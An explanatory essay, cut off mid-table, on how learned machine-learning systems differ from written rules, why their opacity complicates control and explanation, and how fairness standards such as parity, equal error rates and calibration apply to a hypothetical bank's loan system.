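# Guiding opaque machine-learning systems toward fairness

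## How does a system that learns differ from a program that follows written rules?

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules for its task. Engineers supply examples, or a score to aim for, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the system until its outputs are right often enough to be useful. This method works on tasks for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules. But the finished system is a mass of numbers, and people often cannot tell from them why it treats one person differently from another. When such a system helps decide who gets a loan or a job, people have reason to ask whether anyone can make it decide fairly.

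Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, which was part of the reason for adopting it. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been dropping steadily. When someone submits ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers about equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black applicants.

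Ten applicants would be weak statistical evidence in a real lawsuit, but the example raises the question of how a system can discriminate by a trait it never sees, and whether anyone can find out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's answer depends on how the bank built the system. If it is a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections) or the product of a genetic algorithm (a procedure that breeds programs by keeping and varying the best performers), it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" race affects the outcome. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a Bayesian network (a map of how some facts make others more probable), an auditor can inspect it and might discover that it uses addresses to pick out people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The address would then be a proxy, a permitted piece of information that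 reveals a protected attribute, in this case race, which should not normally affect the decision.

### A written rule and a learned one

Suppose the bank's programmer simply writes the lending policy down:

```
If the loan is more than four times yearly income, refuse.
If the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, refuse.
Otherwise, approve.
```

A written rule is an instruction that a programmer states and the machine carries out. If a lender uses such a rule to refuse applicants, a court can ask whoever chose the threshold to explain it, and a refused applicant can find out which line was responsible. But the rule can be crude, treating someone who missed one payment during a hospital stay exactly like someone who misses payments all the time. The programmer can fix that only by adding a line about hospitals, and then another line for each new exception.

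To get a learned rule, a bank starts instead with records of its past loans and whether they were repaid. In a simple version, each applicant is represented by a row of three numbers: income in units of 100,000 dollars, time in the current job in units of ten years, and the count of recently missed payments. The system multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A total near 1 predicts that the applicant will repay, a total near 0 predicts default, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The weights are the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

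Say that partway through training the weights stand at 0.5 for income, 0.4 for time in the job and −0.3 for missed payments. The next record concerns someone who earned 60,000 dollars, had held a job for five years and had missed one payment. The score is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.20

which predicts default. But this borrower repaid. The right answer was 1, so the error is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Training now corrects each weight with a fixed formula:

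new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × feature

The learning rate is a small number that keeps any one record from counting too much. With a rate of 0.1, the weight on missed payments moves from −0.3 to −0.3 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 1 = −0.22, so a missed payment now counts a little less against the next applicant. The same step moves the other two weights to 0.548 and 0.44. The same borrower would now score about 0.33, which is still a refusal. Because a single record changes little, the procedure runs through thousands of them, many times over, until the errors stop shrinking.

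The formula comes from calculus. If half the square of the error measures how wrong the system is on a record, then changing each weight in proportion to the error times its feature reduces that quantity fastest. A person wrote the formula, but numbers such as −0.22 came from applying it to the records. The learned rule consists of the final weights and the pattern of approvals and refusals they produce.

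Adding one more feature can reproduce the situation in the lawsuit. Suppose the bank adds a number that is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain poor district and 0 otherwise, with a starting weight of zero. An applicant from the district scores 0.60, but the records show a default. The error is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, so the weight on the address falls to 0 + 0.1 × (−0.60) × 1 = −0.06. If people in the district have defaulted more often than their incomes and jobs would predict, perhaps because a factory closed, the weight will settle below zero, and living in the district will lower every resident's score. If most residents are Black, the system will disproportionately lower Black applicants' scores, even though it does not use race as a feature. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, and whether it is unfair depends on what fairness requires of a lender.

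With four weights, an auditor would spot the −0.06 in seconds, but a neural network chains together a great many weighted sums. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to it, commonly by replacing any negative result with zero, and passes the result to units in the next layer. (Without the nonlinear function, the whole chain would reduce to one big weighted sum.) Training works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. In principle, this is the procedure that produced −0.22. But a weight deep inside the network multiplies the output of another unit, which is already a mixture, so the weight doesn't correspond to income, address or anything else with a name. The influence of an address may be spread over thousands of weights that also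 carry some of the influence of income and age. Large language models have billions of parameters. Reading out the first billion at one per second would take almost 32 years and would not explain why the bank refused anybody.

### Examples, rewards and text

The procedure just described, learning from examples, is called supervised learning. Training adjusts the parameters so that outputs match given answers, which requires a right answer for every record. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, needs only a score for what the system did. A loan system trained this way would approve some applicants and refuse others, the bank would count its profit, and training would make the profitable kinds of decision more likely. But a refusal earns nothing and doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. A system that starts refusing some group early on may therefore never collect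 the data that would correct it, unless its designers make it approve a few applicants from that group at random.

Google DeepMind's Go programs learned in two different ways. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) recounts that the company trained AlphaGo, the first program to beat some of the world's best professionals at Go, on data from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. This worked because winning or losing gave the program an exact score. A bank can score its profit exactly, but it has no comparable score for fairness.

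Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use both methods in turn. They begin with text prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Suppose the passage runs "the bank turned down her", the next word is "application", and the model gave that word a probability of 2 per cent. Training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability slightly. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of writing produces a system that can continue almost any text, and can do so as fluently when the text is bigoted as when it is fair. The system is not yet an assistant, since it may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it trained on.

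Post-training is the later training that turns this predictor into an assistant that behaves as intended. Developers train the model on sample conversations, so it is again learning from examples. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to train a second system, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. The language model then learns by trial and error. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common variant, another AI model replaces the human judges. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) credits these feedback methods with making possible a multi-billion-dollar market in AI services. However, it considers them ill-suited, at least in theory, to keeping more complex agents within society's norms, because such agents act in the world as well as producing text.

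A bank could give its applications to a language model and tell it, in English, to disregard race. Although this instruction resembles a written rule, it is one more input to a learned system, and its effect depends on parameters that nobody wrote. The machine executes the programmer's three lines, by contrast, exactly as written. The English instruction may work very well, but only testing can establish that it does, because no line of the program guarantees it.

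### What people still choose

People still shape a learned rule, partly by choosing the data. If people at the bank train the system on which applicants the loan officers approved, it will learn to copy the officers' decisions, including their prejudices. They may instead train it on who repaid, but repayment records cover only people to whom the bank has lent money.

Engineers choose the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. The formula above counts refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one as the same kind of mistake, but a bank could count one as worse or add a penalty for gaps between groups. Engineers also choose the architecture, which in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story determines whether an auditor can discover that the system uses applicants' addresses. They choose the tests too. Normally they hold back some records from training and measure how well the system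 does on those, but a single accuracy figure can look excellent while approvals for Black applicants fall, so somebody has to decide to break the figure down by race. The cut-off of 0.5 is also a written rule within the learned system.

These choices don't determine which rule the system learns, since many different rules can fit the same examples, but they do determine who is answerable for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry that people will pretend otherwise. Officials already cite established procedures to avoid blame when things go wrong, and a machine's verdict could serve them even better because it appears impartial.

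### Why nobody can read the result

A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its parameters why it decides as it does. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a bank knows how its system works but treats it as a trade secret. The second is lack of expertise. Even if the bank hands over everything, the applicant and the judge cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself, where the mathematics that fits millions of numbers to data bears little resemblance to the way people give and follow reasons.

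These sources of opacity call for different remedies. A court order ends secrecy, and an expert witness makes up for a judge's lack of training. Neither helps much when the obstacle is scale, because even the engineers who built the system and can see every parameter cannot work out the reason for a decision from them. A bank with a good lawyer can make even a simple decision tree opaque by keeping it secret. If a bank used a huge neural network, it could publish the whole network and still leave everyone as puzzled as before. Whether people can guide a learned system they cannot read is a question about opacity from scale.

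Programs that follow written rules can also be unpredictable. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observe in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers work on separate components of a modern machine, so there may be no one person or group who fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position, because there are far too many, and if they had, the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a champion, they had to give up predicting its particular moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

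Learned systems deserve separate attention partly because their steps are harder to interpret. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its method of searching for moves and could in principle trace a surprising move back through steps they understood. Engineers can also trace every multiplication in a neural network, but those steps have no agreed meaning. The other reason is that nobody disputes what counts as winning at chess, while people disagree about which outcomes are right for loans, which makes confidence that a system will steer toward the right ones less useful.

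### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, which led him to the idea of teaching the machine.

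Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be easy to write. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause.

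Turing's proposed teaching method amounts to trial and error. The builder designs the machine so that whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal becomes less likely to recur, and whatever it did before a reward signal becomes more likely. Turing noted that this doesn't require the machine to have feelings. He also saw the method's main weakness, which is that a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey only as much information as the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted to use rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then teach it mostly through those orders. The makers of today's language models reverse this sequence, first training the model on text so that it learns language and then using rewards.

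Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if rules govern it completely, a puzzle that the loan example raises. He answered that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious ones that hold only temporarily. In the loan system, the correction formula stays fixed while the weights change.

Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He was describing opacity, and suggesting that people might control an opaque machine by predicting its behaviour instead of inspecting its mechanism. He offered little evidence that this would work. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) reports that he tried to train a machine with an incomplete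 program, using a "pain" signal to cancel tentative instructions and a "pleasure" signal to make them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so he relied on a person following rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned very slowly, and he called the result disappointing.

### Rules from above, habits from below

Turing wanted to educate a machine to make it intelligent. The idea that education might also make it behave well belongs to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers. The field's standard vocabulary comes from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which sorts the possible strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. The basic contrast between top-down and bottom-up is older. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) traces it to a 1991 paper by James Gips and a 2000 paper by Allen and two other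 colleagues.

A top-down designer picks an ethical theory or a set of principles and encodes it, much as the programmer encoded the lending policy. This approach is attractive because people can check the result. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) says an important strength of the approach is the possibility of formal verification, which is a mathematical proof about what a program will do. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues for it partly on the grounds that the systems behave predictably and people can scrutinise their decisions.

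Ethical principles are hard to program. Allen and colleagues argue that the ones philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that some cannot be computed because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Wallach (2007) adds that a machine following several duties needs some way to rank them when they conflict, and needs to know a great deal about people before it can apply any of them. For example, before a bank could program the rule "treat equally qualified applicants equally", somebody would have to define "qualified", and most of the moral disagreement is about that definition.

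A designer working bottom-up does not write a moral theory into the machine. The machine learns from examples of good judgement, or tries things and receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. The designer avoids having to choose between philosophers but still needs a target. In evolution the fittest survive, and Wallach asks how one would specify the survival of the "most moral". Allen and colleagues question why training a machine should work better than children's moral development, which does not reliably produce moral adults. Misselhorn objects that it is hard to say when such a system has acquired a moral capacity, to predict how it will develop, and to reconstruct how it reached a decision. She concludes that bottom-up systems belong under strictly controlled laboratory conditions.

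Her objections are good, but the industry has not followed her advice and sells language models trained on feedback. These models also fit poorly into the old categories of top-down and bottom-up, because they can combine both. A developer may write a model specification, describing how the model should behave and why, and then instil it through training.

The third option is a hybrid, in which people fix a framework of values and learning adapts it to particular cases. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) offers a proof of concept for a system that matches kidney patients with donors. The system's designers asked members of the public which features of patients are morally relevant, and built the algorithm around the answers instead of a philosopher's theory. They hoped to combine principles that people can understand when they ask for a justification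 with learning that can cope with complicated facts.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bank already combines the two approaches, since it adds one written rule, a ban on seeing race, to a system that otherwise learns its rule. The system obeys the ban but can still use addresses, which can indicate race. As in the kidney example, the bank could also let people approve a short list of features, with addresses left out, before training sets the weights. That is sensible for a system with four weights, but a large neural network combines its inputs into thousands of intermediate quantities during training, and nobody can list those for the public to approve.

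## Must we understand a learned rule in order to control it?

"Control" covers at least four abilities: predicting what a system will do, explaining its decisions, changing how it decides, and stopping it. A bank can, to a large extent, predict, change and stop a loan system that nobody can read, but explaining why the system refused somebody is much harder without a readable rule. The argument over whether opaque systems are acceptable is largely about how much this difficulty matters.

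### Four kinds of control

Stopping a system requires the least understanding. The bank can disconnect its loan system and hand the applications back to its officers without knowing anything about the weights. But it needs someone with the authority to do this, officers who can still do the work, and a way to notice that something is wrong. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, approvals for Black applicants had already been falling steadily, and switching the system off would not have reversed the earlier refusals.

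Up to a point, the bank can predict what the system will do from inputs and outputs alone. It can test one application by entering it, and it can estimate the system's general behaviour by running thousands of past applications through it and counting the refusals. If the system refuses 30 per cent of them, it will probably refuse about 30 per cent of similar applicants next month. But next month's applicants may not be similar, perhaps because a recession has begun or the bank has opened branches in another region. This is the problem of generalisation, which is how a system behaves in cases unlike those it was trained on. A readable rule is more helpful here, because anyone who reads "if the loan is more than four times yearly income, refuse" knows what will happen to a kind of applicant the bank has never met.

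To change an opaque system, the bank alters the data or the objective, retrains the system and measures the result. In the earlier four-weight example, the bank could directly set the weight on the address to zero. In a large neural network, nobody knows in advance which weights to edit, although researchers are developing methods for looking inside. The bank can delete addresses from the records and retrain, but the network may then infer the district from other data, such as the branch where each person applied. The bank will discover this only if it tests for it.

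Explanation is more complicated, because the word has two meanings. The borrower in our example scored 0.20, and the bank approves only scores above 0.5. Someone who could not see the weights could still submit altered versions of the application and find that the system approves this person at any income above 120,000 dollars, twice the real figure, or with more than twelve and a half years in the job instead of five. These are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the facts that would have reversed the decision. Both are true, and an applicant might find either useful. They would also find that removing the borrower's one missed payment, which looks like the obvious remedy, raises the score to exactly 0.50, so the bank would still refuse the loan.

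The altered applications show the effects of the details someone thought to change, but not the rule itself. Suppose an applicant from the poor district would score 0.53 if the system ignored addresses, but the weight of −0.06 lowers the total to 0.47. Resubmitting the application with a different address would reverse the decision and expose the problem. But a neural network might infer the district from a dozen other details, and then changing the address alone might make no difference.

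### Rudin's case for readable models

A common response to this difficulty is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one, and offer it as an explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is a mistake. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that matches it on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent.

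An imitation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race, which the original never considers. Conversely, an imitation built on income might closely match a bank's system that relies on addresses, and the bank would then have an innocent but incorrect explanation to show the court.

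Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read in the first place, at least when a decision deeply affects someone's life. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and much of the evidence against it comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its maker keeps the formula secret, and computing a score requires more than 130 pieces of information. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, tested whether a very short list of rules could predict as well as COMPAS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017).

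Their program searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. They set it at 0.005, so another rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. The program also proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better on this measure. The data were 6,907 records of people in Broward County, Florida, and the task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In seven of the ten rounds the program produced this list or a close variant:

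```
If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict a new charge.
Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict a new charge.
Otherwise, predict no new charge.
```

This rule was learned from data, though it looks like one a police sergeant might have written. Across the ten rounds, the lists were right in 66.5 per cent of test cases on average. COMPAS was right in 66.0 per cent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is well within the variation between rounds. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no" for everyone in the data would have been right about 54 per cent of the time.

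COMPAS is an odd comparison for this argument because its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the secrecy gave the courts no extra accuracy. A more relevant result comes from Angelino and colleagues, who ran eight other methods on the same records, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

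Being readable did not make the list fair either. It wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for white defendants, the same pattern that is at the centre of a long dispute about COMPAS. But the list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so anyone can see where the pattern might come from. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes against 2.6 for white defendants.

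Short rules have practical advantages too. They need less data, so clerks have fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who read the four lines above could see whether they take the charge into account.

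For the bank, the best evidence comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, the company behind the main American consumer credit score. Entrants had to predict which homeowners would repay a line of credit secured on their homes. FICO expected them to build an opaque model and then explain it, but Chen, Lin and colleagues built a readable one, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Each of the 23 features already meant something to a lender, and the team observed that most methods perform almost equally well on such data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that this approach lost no accuracy.

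A still simpler entry did lose some accuracy. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with just two rules of three conditions each, which was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for the best models. Over 100,000 similar applications, that difference would mean about 2,000 more mistakes, which would matter to a bank and to the people it wrongly refused.

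Rudin argues that simple models do so well because a limited set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular task.

Rudin therefore proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the idea so that whoever deploys an opaque model must show that no readable model comes close to its accuracy. That would be very hard to show, since failing to find a model doesn't prove there isn't one. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies using opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would be easier to enforce, and it would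 also force companies to try building readable models.

### Where readable models run out

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured or tabular data, where each column has a meaning before training begins, such as a loan file with columns for income, debt and missed payments. It is weaker for photographs, because no single pixel means anything. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical sparrow, and that are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. People can follow those comparisons, but a neural network still computes the similarity.

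No existing readable model can summarise contracts, answer customers' complaints and translate both as a language model can. A bank that wants these abilities has to accept an opaque system. It could limit the opacity by using a language model to extract figures from an applicant's letters and a readable rule to decide on the application. People could then inspect how the rule used the figures, but not how the language model extracted them.

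So Rudin has a good case against using an opaque system to score ordinary loan files, where the bank would lose little by switching to a readable one. People need some other way to decide whether to use opaque systems that have no readable substitute.

### People are opaque too

One reply is that society already relies on people, who are opaque decision-makers too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A loan officer can always give a reason for a refusal. But the refusal may have come from a reaction to the applicant's clothes in the first few seconds, and the officer may not know it.

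Psychologists have shown that people can be badly wrong about their own reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine's explanation should resemble the ones people give each other. It should give the main factors, roughly how much each counted, and perhaps what would have changed the result. They think regulators who insist on seeing a system's internal workings are demanding something no judge or loan officer could provide.

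Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that equal opacity does not mean equal risk. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform, and long experience has taught people what to expect from them. Learned systems change quickly and differ with their data and goals. Hill worries that they will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. This is plausible, but Hill gives no example of a new prejudice, and human lenders refused people by district long before they had computers.

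Scale provides another reason to treat the two differently. One model may decide millions of applications. Zerilli and colleagues anticipate this point and answer that some people also have enormous influence. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, so the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. That is reasonable, but it overlooks how errors combine. If fifty loan officers have fifty different prejudices, someone whom one officer refuses can try another. If every branch uses the same model, the same sort of person meets the same refusal everywhere. (Scale also has an advantage, since an auditor can put ten thousand invented applications to a model in an afternoon and could never do that to a loan officer.)

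People can also be questioned, and giving a reason seems to change what they do next, even if their answers are as unreliable as Johansson's experiment suggests. In follow-up studies, people who had defended a photograph they had not chosen tended to choose it when asked again. A loan officer who tells a colleague that she refused someone for a short work history has also made a kind of commitment, and if she approves a similar applicant the next day, the colleague can ask her why. A second model that produces explanations for an opaque one creates no such commitment, because its output does not affect the opaque model's later decisions.

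The double-standard argument succeeds against anyone who would reject a machine merely for being opaque and then give its work to a person with a worse record. It is weaker as a defence of opacity that the bank could avoid, because the bank chooses its model, while nobody can make a loan officer's brain readable.

### Reliability without explanation

Medicine offers a different argument for using opaque systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without being certain how it stabilises mood. They were justified in using both because they had good evidence that the drugs helped. Doctors have also sometimes been misled by explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and many women had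 the operation before trials showed the theory was false. On this view, patients need evidence that a diagnostic system works, and more of them will die if doctors insist on a readable system when an opaque one detects more disease.

A neural network trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Their death rate in the records was lower because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Rich Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a less accurate model that doctors could read and correct. A defender of opaque systems can answer that the network correctly predicted what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a purpose nobody had tested. Both are right, but testers have to know which purposes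 to check, and reading a model is one way to find out. A bank could have the same problem if its officers lent to people with missed payments only after unusually careful checks, because its records would then make missed payments look harmless.

The argument from medicine also applies imperfectly to loans. A clinical trial can follow everybody who takes a drug, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A patient mostly wants to get better, while a refused applicant may also want to know whether the bank has wronged her, which she cannot learn from an accuracy figure. The argument has limits even in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

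### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. This right applies regardless of whether philosophers think people need an explanation. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate or complete. A dispute over a phone contract has since settled part of that question.

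A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

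According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling of 27 February, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise or intelligible. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude the right to this information when a trade secret is involved.

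The ruling allows opaque models and requires less than Rudin wants, but the words "actually applied" make it risky for a lender to rely on an imitation that matches the model's outputs by a different method. A lender with a two-rule model could comply by writing one paragraph. A lender with a large neural network could easily report which data went in and which changes would have reversed the decision, but would have more trouble describing the principles the model applied.

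The right to an explanation also belongs to individuals, but discrimination often shows up only when someone compares how different people were treated. Laws that require audits are meant to produce that comparison. Suppose the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story had sent an explanation to each of the ten mortgage applicants. Each rejected applicant might have received a plausible account based on income and job history, but none would have learned how the bank treated the other nine.

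## What would it mean for the system to act fairly?

Judging whether a bank treated its applicants fairly requires a standard for comparing its decisions. The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story relied on ignoring race, which the law requires of lenders in most circumstances, but a system that ignores race can still discriminate through proxies such as addresses.

### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

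Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental tool for rating job applicants on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to ignore those terms, but they could not rule out that the programs would find others. The tool also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

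A hiring system can learn to favor men without being told any applicant's sex, because anything that separates men's résumés from women's will help it imitate a company that has mostly hired men. A bank could ban the protected attribute and its most obvious proxies, but it would first have to decide what counts as a proxy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several competing definitions of a proxy. One counts anything strongly correlated with the protected attribute. But nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, while most women studied somewhere else, so it is unclear whether attending one is correlated strongly enough with being a woman to count. A stricter definition counts something as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its link with the protected attribute. A postcode would then not be a proxy for race in lending,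 since it also reveals something about wealth. Other philosophers say a postcode is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination determined who lives where.

The historical definition fits the lawsuit best, but it covers a great deal, including income, which past discrimination also affected. A bank that may not consider income can hardly lend responsibly. So the bank cannot make its system fair just by choosing the inputs carefully, and also has to look at the system's decisions.

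### Standards for judging the decisions

Suppose the system gives each applicant a risk score, which is an estimated probability of default, and the bank refuses everyone above some cut-off. (With the loan score described earlier, high numbers predicted repayment instead.) In the formulas below, A and B are the two groups, P is probability, and the upright bar means "among".

The simplest standard is equal approval rates, which researchers call statistical parity:

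P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Demographic parity requires a system to select similar proportions of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where a law may require such proportions. In lending, it ignores who would repay. If 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would default, a bank that foresaw every default and lent only to those who would repay would violate demographic parity, because it would approve 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B.

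Equal error rates take repayment into account. The bank can make two kinds of mistake, refusing someone who would have repaid (a false positive, since the system is looking for defaults) or approving someone who then defaults (a false negative). This standard requires each kind to be equally common in both groups:

P(refuse | would repay, A) = P(refuse | would repay, B)

P(approve | would default, A) = P(approve | would default, B)

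Calibration concerns what the bank can infer from a score. If the system gives a hundred people in group A a risk score of 0.3, about thirty of them should default, and the same should hold in group B. For every score s,

P(default | score s, A) = P(default | score s, B) = s

Predictive parity is a similar standard for yes-or-no decisions. It requires that the share of applicants refused by the bank who would have defaulted, called the positive predictive value (PPV), be the same in both groups.

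Counterfactual fairness asks about one person at a time. Would the bank have made the same decision if this applicant had belonged to the other group? Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, restate a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. For an applicant from group A whose file contains the facts z, it comes to

P(refused as a member of A | z, A) = P(refused as a member of B | z, A)

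Both sides concern the same person, who actually belongs to A. The right-hand side describes an imaginary world in which that person belongs to B, where other facts might also differ. Had a Black applicant been white, she might have grown up in another district and gone to another school. The comparison therefore requires a causal model, an account of which facts depend on race, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a reliable one is hard to obtain. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a person belonged to another group. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that being steered toward mathematics, for example, is part of what it is to be male in our society, so nobody can hypothetically change a person's sex and hold everything else fixed.

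Testers usually run a paired test instead of using a causal model. They give the system two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership and compare the decisions. With a language model, they might submit the same loan application twice under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

A paired test detects the direct influence of whatever the testers change. The four-weight loan system from earlier would pass any paired test for race, because its form has no race entry for testers to change. It would fail a paired test for addresses, but only testers who already suspected addresses would think to run that test.

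### Why the standards conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would default. In both groups, the system approves 40 per cent of the people who would default, and 60 per cent of the people it refuses would have defaulted. A refusal is therefore equally reliable in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
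| Of these, refused | 120 | 240 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, refused | 80 | 160 |
| All refusals | 200 | 400 |

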